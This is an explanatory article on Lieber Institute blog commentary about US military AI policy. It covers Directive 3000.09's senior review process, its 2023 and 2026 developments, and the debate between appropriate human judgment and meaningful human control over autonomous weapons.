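# Lieber Institute commentary on US military AI policy: Directive 3000.09 and the Political Declaration

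## The Lieber Institute and the US policies its contributors discuss

The Lieber Institute for Law and Warfare, a research centre at the United States Military Academy at West Point, studies the law of armed conflict and publishes a blog called Articles of War. Several contributors to the blog have written about two US policy texts on military artificial intelligence (AI). Directive 3000.09 is the Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, which the department issued in 2012 and reissued in 2023. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is a statement of good practice that the United States launched in February 2023 and revised that November.

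The blog covers much more than these two texts. Posts on the Lieber Institute's *Emerging Technologies* page discuss topics including a Turkish-made attack drone in Libya, AI-assisted targeting in Gaza, soldiers who steer weapons through brain implants, and the Pentagon's buying of cheap drones. A series on autonomous weapons and legal accountability has at least ten posts and covers China and Russia, among other countries.

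The Lieber Institute is at West Point, but its *Shawn Steene* page, for one of the blog's guest authors, carries a disclaimer that authorship does not indicate affiliation with the blog, the Institute or the academy. Readers therefore can't take a post's defense of US policy as the Army's own, or its criticism as a sign of dissent at West Point. How much weight a post deserves depends on its argument and on what its author was in a position to know.

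The contributors' ties to the US military differ a good deal. Steene, who wrote about the Political Declaration, and Merel Ekelhof both worked in the Pentagon, and Chris Jenks advised the Army. These three can report how officials understood a phrase, which an outsider can only infer from the published text, but they also have some stake in the policy looking sound. Benjamin Perrin, Masoud Zamani and Gerald Mako write as outsiders.

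The Institute is also preparing the *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*. According to the manual's page on the Institute's website, Michael Schmitt and Sean Watts lead the work, with Klaudia Klonowska as managing director. Drafting began in January 2025, and the Institute expects the project to run into 2027. Partner institutions have held workshops on topics including maritime law, cyber operations and state responsibility, and the Institute plans to consult state representatives. The manual is meant to be a practical guide for commanders and their legal advisers to the international law that already applies to AI in war, which is a different subject from US policy. The blog is a separate project, and its posts are not drafts of the manual.

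### What the two texts are

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced that text on 25 January 2023 and is the current public version. It binds the whole department, from the Secretary's office to the combatant commands that run operations. Its central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Some autonomous weapons also need approval from top defence officials, known as senior review. The policy does not cover cyber capabilities, mines or unarmed vehicles.

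The department's officers and officials have to follow the Directive, but Congress did not enact it, and the department's leaders can rewrite it. It does not bind other countries.

The Political Declaration is not legally binding on any state, including the United States. States that endorse it announce that they intend to follow a set of measures for the responsible military use of AI. It is broader than the Directive in that it covers military AI generally, not only weapons.

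### Weapons and the law that applies to them

Under the Directive, an autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". For example, the US Navy's Phalanx gun in its automatic mode detects an incoming missile, tracks it and fires, while a sailor watches and can stop the gun. The department calls such a weapon "operator-supervised" but still counts it as autonomous because it needs no further human input to fire.

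A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The usual example is a "fire and forget" missile, which homes in on an enemy aircraft by itself after the pilot has chosen the aircraft and launched. The weapon may also do other tasks alone, such as finding possible targets and timing the shot, as long as the operator decides which targets to attack.

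Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends heavily on what counts as a specific group of targets. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts, so a munition that an operator sends to destroy the column on a certain road is semi-autonomous. A munition sent to search an area for any tank of a given model is autonomous, because a model is not a specific group and the munition is selecting the target.

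The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon also depends on what the weapon is meant to do rather than everything it could do. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that the US military fields some weapons as semi-autonomous although they can act autonomously. The same hardware can therefore fall under different approval rules depending on its intended use.

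Neither definition mentions AI. Phalanx entered service around 1980, long before modern machine learning. When the department reissued the Directive, an official told Garamone that not all autonomous weapons would use AI, though AI would probably play a growing part (*DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, 2023).

International humanitarian law (IHL), which the US military calls the law of war or the law of armed conflict, applies to all of these weapons. Three of its rules come up constantly in the commentary:

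- Distinction: attackers must direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality: they must not launch an attack if they expect the incidental harm to civilians to be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- Precautions: they must take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as verifying the target, choosing a less harmful weapon, or calling off an attack when the facts change.

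In a legal review, a state checks whether its forces can lawfully use a new weapon before they use it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, requires states that are party to the treaty to conduct these reviews. The United States is not a party, but its defence policy requires reviews, and under the Directive they must cover all applicable domestic and international law.

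States have discussed lethal autonomous weapon systems in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. An Articles of War post, "How the UN Bought Time for the World to Understand Autonomous Weapons", covers the end of the group's decade-long mandate. Its author concedes that the final report does little more than restate existing international humanitarian law.

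### Where the Directive stands in December 2026

Most of the blog's commentary on the Directive assumes that the human-judgment rule is in force. In March 2026, *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing*, by the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch, said that a Pentagon memo on AI that January had "apparently removed" the rule. If that were right, much of the commentary would be about a requirement that no longer applies.

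The memo's public text does not support the claim. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon has also been called since September 2025, issued the six-page memo on 9 January over the signature of Secretary Pete Hegseth. Hegseth orders the armed forces to become "AI-first" and tells them to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". He mentions neither Directive 3000.09 nor human judgment. The first page of the directive's 2023 version has a line cancelling its predecessor, but the memo has no line cancelling the directive. Outsiders cannot check the memo's classified annex.

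Later documents also suggest that the human-judgment standard was still in force. On 21 April the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) described the standard in the present tense, as something the Directive requires. It also noted that the defence act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Secretary to notify the congressional defence committees of any change to the Directive within 30 days, with reasons, but it mentioned no such notice. In June the president ordered an update to the Directive, which would be odd if its central rule had already been dropped.

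Human Rights Watch's claim about the direction of US policy was better supported. Hegseth's memo set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive requirements that are not in statute, and the Directive's requirements are not. The Directive's own waiver, which the deputy secretary can grant in cases of urgent military need, covers only the senior review, but on a plain reading the board could also waive the human-judgment rule. Hegseth also told the Pentagon's chief AI office to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memo. The Directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's responsible-AI strategy, so rewriting the strategy would change what the Directive requires without amending it. Officials could weaken the rule in either of these ways, but neither would repeal it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous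 Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the memo more accurately, as implying that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

The memo also required new contracts for AI services to permit "any lawful use", a requirement central to a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic refused to allow the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth directed the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts. The Congressional Research Service reports that a district court granted it a preliminary injunction on 26 March and that a federal appeals court denied its motion for a stay on 8 April.

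A substantive change to the Directive may come from a presidential order. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, Trump gave the Secretary 90 days to issue an update and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) notes that the Directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. The order calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". It does not contain the phrase "human judgment", so the president has not told the Pentagon whether to keep or drop that standard.

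Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth a week later to object to the pace. His letter, as reported in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), is mostly about military risk. He warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire or to deaths among a host country's civilians, and that the United States could lose bases or overflight rights as a result. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he was less worried about the update because he trusts the military to want weapons that work reliably (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

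A Defense Department official told the same outlet that under the Directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The remark is further evidence that the department considered the policy to be in effect in June, but it describes the policy poorly. "In the loop" normally means that a person selects each target or target group, and the Directive permits weapons that select their own targets. The Congressional Research Service states explicitly that the human-judgment requirement does not mean a human must be in the loop.

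According to Tan, the update was still pending on 24 July. The 90 days ended on 3 September. As of early December, there is no publicly known reissue and no report that the Pentagon missed its deadline. The Pentagon may have revised the directive without publishing it. The January 2023 text is the latest public version, so it is the one to compare with the blog's arguments.

Congress may yet put part of the Directive into law, which would stop the Pentagon from rewriting that part on its own. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal year 2027, which would codify the human-judgment standard and the existing review process. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would also require autonomous weapons to have supervision by human operators, a means of intervening or terminating, fail-safes that allow manual control,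 and records of the data and logic behind target selection. This looks stricter than the Directive, whose definition of an autonomous weapon also covers systems without an operator override. The draft would require the department to keep a repository of failures and near misses, and would prohibit using AI for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

In its draft, the committee urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI rather than hold the technology back. The Republican majority accepted text that largely follows a Democratic bill. One weakness is that the testing office that would check these weapons faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. Another, as NOTUS observes, is that the draft does not spell out what appropriate human judgment means. It lists features that a weapon must have, which are easier to verify but do not define the standard.

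These provisions are still best treated as proposals. They come from a committee draft that had not reached the Senate floor in June, and there is no confirmation that it has been enacted since. The Pentagon is going ahead with plans for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which needs authority from Congress. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command's planners aim for a first operating capability by October 2027 and expect Hegseth to delegate the powers he already has if legislation does not come.

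## How Directive 3000.09 reviews autonomous weapons

Every new US weapon has to pass testing and a legal review. For some autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense also requires a senior review, in which three top officials must approve the weapon before formal development and three must approve it again before fielding. The Directive does not ban any type of weapon, but Lawfare reports a widespread belief, inside and outside the department, that it does. A former official whose office rewrote the policy recalls in War on the Rocks that many people in the Pentagon thought autonomous weapons were prohibited.

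### One drone's path to approval

Suppose the Army wants a small drone that flies to a stretch of countryside, searches for any tank of a given model and destroys what it finds, with no operator approving the target. The drone is autonomous because its operator has chosen a type of target rather than particular tanks. Whether it also needs senior review depends on whether it fits one of four exemptions:

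- semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend occupied bases, or ships, aircraft and vehicles with people aboard, against attacks that come very fast or in overwhelming numbers;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming.

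The last three exemptions cover only weapons that target equipment, not people. The Phalanx gun on a crewed warship fits the second exemption. The tank-hunting drone fits none of them, because it attacks with lethal force and isn't defending anything. Adding a supervisor who could stop it would not make it exempt, since supervised weapons are exempt only when they defend. If the Army rebuilt the drone so that an operator picked each tank, it would become semi-autonomous and exempt, but the Army would also have to remove the autonomous mode, because a weapon with both modes needs the review.

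Exempt weapons skip only the senior review. They must still undergo testing and legal review, and their design must allow for appropriate human judgment.

Each military service makes the first decision about whether its own weapon is exempt from senior review. The Directive tells the services to submit weapons that need approval, and it requires department rules for them to document any exemption in writing. A working group of officials can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but the Directive provides for this only when a service asks. A service that wanted to avoid review would therefore have some room to describe its weapon favourably.

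If the drone needs review, the Army can build and test early prototypes first. Formal development begins at a set milestone for the largest programmes and after the preliminary design review for others. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the drone at that stage. They must approve it again before fielding, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Fielding means operational use, which includes sending a prototype into combat but not taking it on an exercise.

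| What officials check | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations show that the controls, training and doctrine allow it |
| Failures | The design minimises their likelihood and consequences | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for changes in environment, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have covered those conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
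| AI ethics | Plans exist to follow the department's AI principles | The AI and its use follow those principles |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

At the first stage, the officials also verify that the drone will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intends and that, if it cannot, it will break off or ask an operator. The drone's design and the plan for using it must account for risks to anything that is not a target.

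The Directive sets no numerical limits for any of these checks. In its glossary, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The research under secretary is supposed to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, and the officials who approve the drone decide how often it may mistake a tractor for a tank.

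Approval covers a design rather than each copy. The Directive requires a new senior review, again at both stages, when a weapon's algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that they fall outside the earlier approval. It does not define "substantially". If the Army later wants the drone to hunt supply trucks as well, for example, that may be a new set of targets.

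In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials who take part in the reviews can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The one-sentence provision does not define urgent need or specify when a waiver expires.

### What the 2023 reissue changed

The Department of Defense's 2012 text had the same basic design as the reissued version. Human Rights Watch published a critical review soon after the reissue but agreed that the new version did not radically change the policy. The definition of an autonomous weapon now says "operator" instead of "human operator", but this edit is less alarming than it looks because the new glossary defines an operator as a person.

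Much of the rest is clarification. The department added the working group, a flowchart of the exemptions, and the rules on modified weapons. Human Rights Watch thought those rules might answer an old complaint that early armed drones escaped proper review because they had begun as unarmed surveillance aircraft. The AI requirements come from the department's five 2020 principles, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Governable means that people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

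Some changes made the review stricter. The 2012 version required a weapon to complete its attack within the intended time, and the 2023 version requires it to stay within the intended area too. The 2023 version also added checks on risks to non-targets and on rapid reprogramming.

Other changes loosened the directive. The 2023 version adds an exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and extends the one for defending bases to weapons located elsewhere and linked by a network. The 2012 text also barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from choosing their own targets if communications failed. The 2023 exemption for semi-autonomous weapons omits this rule. The omission probably matters less than it appears to, because a drone intended to choose targets whenever jamming cut its link would count as autonomous and need senior review.

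The 2023 directive also removed an exception from the waiver, which in 2012 could not lift the requirement for a legal review. A separate paragraph that cannot be waived still requires the services to conduct legal reviews. Army lawyers would therefore still have to review the drone, but with a waiver, top officials would no longer have to confirm that the review had been done before the drone reached the troops.

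Human Rights Watch also objected to several changes of wording. It noted that "shall" had become "will", which could suggest a weaker duty. A Pentagon official told the group that this followed the department's style guide, which does tell writers not to use "shall". The group's objection to "sufficient confidence" is stronger. The 2012 directive required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, whereas the current one requires them to provide sufficient confidence that they will. No test can guarantee how a weapon will behave in combat, so the new wording is more realistic, but it also gives officials more discretion over how much testing is enough.

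The new definition of "unintended engagement" includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage". The group's objection that the definition now covers only force used against the wrong target, and ignores other harm to civilians, is therefore wrong. The group quoted only the part of the sentence that comes before that phrase.

### Has any weapon gone through the senior review?

In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the department had not yet required a senior review for any weapon. The outlet suggested that either no proposed weapon had the features that trigger a review, or any that did had received a waiver. The first explanation seems more likely for that period, partly because the exemptions cover Phalanx and fire-and-forget missiles. Human Rights Watch reports that the Congressional Research Service gave a similar explanation at the time, saying there was nothing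 to review because the United States was not known to be developing lethal autonomous weapons.

That explanation has become less convincing as the Pentagon has bought more autonomous systems. There is still no public record of a completed review. At a briefing in January 2023, an official told Human Rights Watch that the department was constantly discussing which weapons fell under the policy but that he could not comment on individual ones. In February 2024, DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the team running Replicator, a programme to field large numbers of cheap autonomous systems, was working closely with the Pentagon's policy office on how the Directive applied to its weapons. This is evidence that officials took the policy seriously, though not that any weapon had gone through the review. In June 2026, DefenseScoop (2026) still described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about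 how it applies the review to specific weapons.

Human Rights Watch's strongest argument is therefore the one against secrecy. It asked the Pentagon to make the reviews transparent and to limit the use of waivers. Without information about either, outsiders can't tell whether the policy rarely applies or officials routinely avoid it. The Pentagon has good reasons to keep the details of a new weapon secret, but it could publish yearly totals of reviews, refusals and waivers without naming any weapons.

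The group understated the scope of the exemptions. It described the weapons exempted for local defence as semi-autonomous, when the Directive exempts operator-supervised autonomous weapons. But it correctly said that the Directive permits autonomous weapons that target people, subject to a senior review that the deputy secretary can waive.

### Buying drones faster than lawyers can review them

Articles of War contributors have written more about legal reviews and procurement than about the senior review. Chris Jenks described the scale of the Pentagon's plans in *The U.S. DoD Replicator Initiative and the Acquisition Process for Autonomous Weapons* (January 2024). Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, had announced Replicator in August 2023. To counter China's military build-up, she wanted several thousand autonomous systems, cheap enough to lose in combat, within 18 to 24 months.

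Jenks writes about the "valley of death", the gap between a working prototype and mass production where many military projects end. He lists what readers should watch for during 2024, but proposes no remedy. The list covers whether the Pentagon explained its plans, whether the Replicator programme got its own money, and how many systems would count as success. Despite its title, the post does not discuss Directive 3000.09 or legal reviews, or compare US practice with that of other states. It is useful mainly for showing how quickly the Pentagon wanted to move. CSIS reports that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has since replaced Replicator, and that the Pentagon requested roughly $54 billion for the group for fiscal year 2027, up from a starting budget of $225 million.

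In July 2025, Hegseth issued a directive to speed up the purchase of small drones. Michael Meier supports that aim in *Unleashing Drone Dominance* (August 2025), but he worries that once units buy and alter their own drones, some weapons will reach the battlefield without a legal review. Senior Pentagon lawyers currently conduct these reviews. Ukraine has used more than 300 drone models, by one count Meier cites, and its soldiers keep attaching new munitions to them. A central office could not keep up with that much change.

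Meier would let military lawyers closer to the front conduct the reviews, with help from the central office to keep them consistent. Significant modifications, but not minor ones, could then trigger a new review. He notes that the Pentagon, unlike the states bound by Article 36, denies that international law requires it to review weapons.

Delegating legal review makes sense when a soldier straps a different grenade to a remotely piloted drone. It would help less with autonomous weapons, which Meier does not treat separately. If a change to the tank-hunting drone took it outside its earlier approval, the Army would still need the three top officials to approve it, even if a brigade lawyer cleared the change in an afternoon. The senior review also requires a legal review coordinated with the Pentagon's general counsel. To speed up changes to these weapons, the department would have to change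 the Directive as well as the rules for lawyers.

In *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, Andrew McKee, the senior legal adviser at US Army Europe and Africa, and Christina Colclough, who teaches at West Point, describe a scenario from a May 2025 symposium. An enemy puts tyres on its tanks, friendly sensors stop recognising them as tanks, and engineers need to update the targeting software within hours. Under Army rules, substantially changing a weapon's intended use or effects invalidates its legal review, and a central office has to issue a new one.

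McKee and Colclough suggest three remedies for the Army. Unit lawyers could write preliminary reviews for senior lawyers to approve later. Once headquarters has cleared a weapon's basic design, field commands could review changes to the weapon, ideally under a stricter definition of a substantial change. Headquarters could also set up a fast-track board that uses AI to help sort urgent cases. The second idea is the most promising because it could work for the senior review too. Under the Directive, new enemy countermeasures can trigger another review, but only if they take the weapon outside its earlier approval. Officials could approve the drone at the start for retraining against disguised tanks of the same model, within tested limits, and reserve a new review for new kinds of target.

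### Reviewing software that allies cannot see

Selling such weapons abroad creates another problem, which Davit Khachatryan discussed in *Diverging Standards in the Legal Review of LAWS* (June 2025). His example is Fury, an uncrewed jet that Anduril is building to fly alongside US fighters. Nearly every NATO member is party to Additional Protocol I, so an ally that buys Fury must make its own legal judgment instead of simply adopting the American one. Its lawyers would need to know how the software distinguishes a threat from a false signal, but Anduril treats that code as a trade secret, and US export rules restrict access to it.

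Khachatryan proposes that US export licences include an annex disclosing the code that allied reviewers need, and that NATO set up a shared team for legal reviews. The proposals address a real obstacle, but the contrast he draws between American policy and European legal duty is weaker in practice. By his own account, fewer than half of NATO's members conduct formal Article 36 reviews, while the United States has reviewed its weapons since 1974. A shared team would probably most help allies that must legally review weapons but have no working system for doing so.

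He is less reliable on the Directive. He attributes the phrase "human-on-the-loop" to it, but the phrase does not appear in the text. It usually means that a person watches a weapon and can stop it, but he uses it for two different arrangements. In the first, a pilot must authorise each of Fury's attacks, which would make the aircraft semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review. In the second, Fury attacks unless the pilot vetoes it in time, which would make it autonomous, and no exemption covers a supervised weapon used to attack. According to *Compliance by Design II*, another Articles of War post, the Air Force envisions aircraft like Fury as semi-autonomous. If so, a software update that gave Fury an autonomous attack mode would require senior review.

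In *Compliance by Design I* (June 2026), Gerald Mako argues that companies should deal with legal problems much earlier, because lawyers cannot properly review a weapon whose behaviour they cannot predict, explain or trace. He says developers should build in legal safeguards from the start, such as geographic limits and ways to abort an attack, and keep records that reviewers can audit. The Directive already requires much of this, though Mako does not discuss it. His post covers only American companies and is the first of several on industry practice in the United States, China, Europe and Israel.

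Mako's main example is a February 2026 test in which Fury switched between two companies' autonomy software mid-flight and completed the same mission points with each. The engineering was impressive, but a legal reviewer could learn little from the test about whether either program can distinguish a military truck from a civilian one. Mako acknowledges that proprietary algorithms are hard to validate, especially under electronic attack, and that companies may limit what reviewers can see. His approach would make reviews easier only if reviewers got the test data and had the expertise to challenge it.

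### Updating the definitions

The definitions determine which weapons need senior review. In July 2026 Tan argued on the website Just Security that the Pentagon should keep its definitions but clarify them in the update the president had ordered. He gave the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, 20 minutes after aerial reconnaissance detected it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones would still count as semi-autonomous if they hunted for the tanks one by one.

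The current text partly answers the question. If the drones can identify the same tanks the operator selected, they are still attacking chosen targets. If they attack any similar tank in the area, they are autonomous, like the tank-hunting drone. But a cheap drone may be unable to tell one tank from another of the same model. Tan is right that the update should settle such cases, because the answer in this one determines whether the swarm needs senior review.

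He also wants the Directive to address AI agents that plan operations and networks in which no single weapon makes the decision. CSIS would go further by defining an autonomous weapon system to include software that commands weapons, if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, both former Pentagon officials, argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (October 2026) that software that recommends targets to commanders is not a weapon system, because people then decide whether to proceed.

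These positions are closer than they look, because software that only recommends targets would also fall outside the CSIS definition. The harder case is a program that assigns targets directly to a group of drones, each of which attacks only its assigned targets. A military service could describe every drone as semi-autonomous if it treated the program's choice as the operator's. The Directive defines an operator as a person, so that reading should fail, but an explicit rule would make it much harder to attempt.

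## Appropriate human judgment or meaningful human control

The Directive's human-judgment rule applies even to weapons that are exempt from senior review. It calls for "appropriate levels" of judgment but does not fix a level or require a person to approve each strike. A commander using the tank-hunting drone could exercise judgment before launch by choosing the area, the hours of the search and the model of tank, and by considering who else might be there. The drone could then attack any matching tank without further human approval.

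Many states and campaigners prefer another standard, meaningful human control, under which people must keep real control over the use of force. The term has no agreed definition. States have debated the two standards for years in the GGE in Geneva, and the outcome could affect whether they may use a weapon like this drone.

### The American argument

In *Human Responsibility Retained* (May 2026), Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani report the arguments that US delegates repeat in the GGE. One is that existing law is enough, because IHL already requires human judgment in distinguishing combatants from civilians, assessing proportionality and taking precautions. Those duties do fall on people, but the law does not specify how much an operator must know when a weapon selects its target, and states disagree about whether this is a gap.

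The delegates also argue that fixed thresholds would hamper US forces against enemies who follow none. Mako and Al-Thani add that a rigid control rule could keep operators in "constant manual mode". That would be a serious drawback, but most supporters of meaningful human control don't ask for it. The elements of such control that states gave the UN Secretary-General in 2024 do not include steering a weapon by hand.

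The remaining argument is that accountability stays with the commanders who set the mission, the operators who monitor it, and the people who design or approve the weapon. This settles who should answer for a bad strike, but it does not ensure that any of them had the information or time to prevent it.

The Americans are more convincing when they say that the right amount of human involvement varies. Mako and Al-Thani suggest that a counter-drone defence under heavy threat may need less human input in the moment than a loitering munition over a city. A loitering munition is an armed drone that circles until it has a target to dive on. Mako and Al-Thani do not develop the example further.

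Dozens of drones may attack a base at once and leave seconds to respond, so a defender who had to approve every shot could lose the base. The targets are machines, and an officer can make most of the decisions beforehand: where to put the gun, when to switch it on, and which part of the sky it may fire into. The main remaining danger is that the gun hits a friendly or civilian aircraft. In a city, by contrast, a car that held only fighters when a loitering munition was launched may have picked up a family ten minutes later. Whether the attack is proportionate depends on who is near the target when the munition dives, so a decision made at launch can quickly go out of date. The munition can also often wait, so less is lost by asking an operator.

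The example shows that one level of human involvement cannot suit every weapon, but a rule could still set a minimum for each kind. It could require an operator's approval for strikes in cities and let a supervised gun fire at drones by itself. The example also does not count against "context-appropriate human judgment and control", the wording that several states wanted in the GGE's draft, because that standard already varies with circumstances. The United States objected to that wording too, so it also opposes the word "control" and new binding rules.

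According to Mako and Al-Thani, the US delegation at the March 2026 session refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Good faith is a weak test here, because an operator who sincerely trusts the machine acts in good faith even with no time to check its work. "Care" could be a stricter test, but only if states agreed on what a careful operator has to do.

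### Whether an operator must be able to stop the weapon

Mako and Al-Thani write that the Directive's standard in practice requires commanders and operators to be able to "understand, intervene in, and override" a weapon's functions when necessary. This overstates what the Directive requires, since it defines autonomous weapons as those that don't need an operator after activation. It treats operator-supervised weapons as only one kind, which it would have little reason to do if every autonomous weapon needed an override.

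The Directive's closest requirements are narrower. It requires an off switch for AI that behaves in unintended ways, and it requires a weapon to break off or request operator input if it cannot finish within its set time and area. Neither requirement gives an operator a general power to veto an attack that is going to plan. The Senate committee's draft defence bill would require a means of intervening, so it is closer than the Directive to what Mako and Al-Thani describe.

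In the commentary's main battlefield example, a US destroyer in the Red Sea launches a loitering munition at a suspected hostile vessel. AI tracks the vessel and the boats around it, and an operator must authorise the attack. The commentary calls the munition semi-autonomous. An operator who makes an informed decision to approve the attack would satisfy most versions of meaningful human control as well as appropriate human judgment, so the example does not show how the two standards differ. They differ over weapons that choose their own targets after launch.

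### When approval becomes a formality

Mako and Al-Thani base their own objection to the US standard on accounts of Lavender, an Israeli AI system that proposed people as targets in the Gaza war that began in October 2023. According to these accounts, the system produced targets faster than its operators could properly examine them, and their approval often became a formality. Mako and Al-Thani accept that Israel's systems and rules of engagement differ markedly from American doctrine, but they worry that in any long, large war, "appropriate" judgment could shrink to nominal oversight in the same way.

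As these accounts describe it, Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, because people authorised the strikes. The example therefore counts at least as strongly against a rule that a person must approve every strike, and meaningful human control would fail in the same conditions if it required only that approval. The problem in these accounts was the number of decisions and the time available for each, and the Directive sets no limit on either. The demonstrations required for a senior review cannot reproduce months of war, and software that only recommends targets may never undergo that review.

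The commentary proposes minimum review protocols, systems that better explain their outputs, and tiered control requirements for high-risk functions, but doesn't specify how they would work. Tiers look the most promising because they would set minimums without imposing the single threshold that the United States objects to. Better explanations would help only operators with time to read them. A minimum review would address the Gaza problem most directly if it limited how many targets each operator handled. A minimum time per target would be easier to write into a rule, but an operator could wait it out without checking anything.

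### The weaknesses of the rival standard

Masoud Zamani examines the phrase "meaningful human control" in *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (March 2025). He traces it to a 2013 paper on British policy towards unmanned systems, which already used it inconsistently. The paper first asked the government to commit to meaningful human control "over individual attacks", then used the phrase to mark out a class of weapons that Britain should never develop. Since then, some writers have treated it as a moral demand, others as a test of how a weapon operates, and others as a way to ensure that states comply with existing law.

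The 2024 report by the UN Secretary-General made the idea more concrete. States wanted people to have enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, and to be able to limit its tasks, targets, duration and area. They also wanted people to be able to change the weapon's mission and to interrupt or deactivate it. The report also lists the ability to exercise judgment "to the extent required by" IHL, but this adds little because it leaves open how much judgment the law requires.

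The list allows a rough comparison of the standards. The tank-hunting drone could meet the requirements on area, time and targets, which resemble the Directive's checks. It would fail the requirements on changing or interrupting the mission if it flew on without a radio link. The US standard could still permit the drone if the judgment before launch was good enough.

Zamani objects that the list treats very different systems alike. Some munitions choose a target after activation and cannot return, but a person decided to launch them, so responsibility is fairly easy to trace. Software that plans military operations may be much further from any human decision, and it is unclear whether the standard would forbid such software or only require an off switch. He also points out that remote control can fail. Russia's Uran-9 ground robot repeatedly lost its remote link in Syria. That is a good reason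 not to rely on a radio link alone, but also to require a weapon to stop safely when the link fails.

He proposes treating meaningful human control as a framework for regulation, which states would apply through legal reviews and limits on design, rather than as a test for soldiers in battle. This would make the phrase more workable, but it would also give up much of what its supporters want, including control over individual attacks, and bring it close to the American position. The Gaza problem would remain, because a sound review before deployment cannot ensure that an operator later has time to think.

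### How other governments divide

In *The Future of Warfare* (February 2025), Benjamin Perrin and Zamani used states' UN submissions and GGE working papers to sort governments into three groups. Traditionalists, including the United States, Russia and Israel, think existing law is adequate. Prohibitionists, such as Serbia and Kiribati, want a treaty that bans autonomous weapons outright. Dualists, including Austria, Germany, France and Italy, want what is often called the two-tier approach, a treaty that bans some of these weapons or uses and regulates the rest.

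These labels are a good guide to who wants a treaty but a poorer guide to what governments think about human control. Russia told the UN that people should have control over these weapons, although it would let "an upper-level control system" intervene in place of a human operator. The prohibitionist label also covers more than one kind of ban. Perrin and Zamani quote treaty language from Kiribati aimed at weapons that people trigger by their presence, or whose target profiles represent people. That wording would not ban a gun that shoots down missiles.

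They do not place China in any group, and doing so would be hard. In *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (March 2026), Mako explains that Beijing calls for human control and supports a treaty "when conditions are ripe", but would ban only weapons that are at once lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to terminate, indiscriminate and able to evolve uncontrollably. Hardly any useful weapon would meet all five conditions, so in practice China's position is close to that of the United States, with wide scope for autonomy under "appropriate" human involvement.

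Russia agrees with the United States more openly. Mako's *No New Rules Needed* (April 2026) describes how both states say that existing law suffices and reject meaningful human control as an international standard, and how Russia leaves the methods of control to each state. Human control does not protect civilians from an operator who means to kill them. Mako contrasts Russia's position with the war in Ukraine, where Russian operators have hunted civilians with drones on fibre-optic cables, under full human control in real time.

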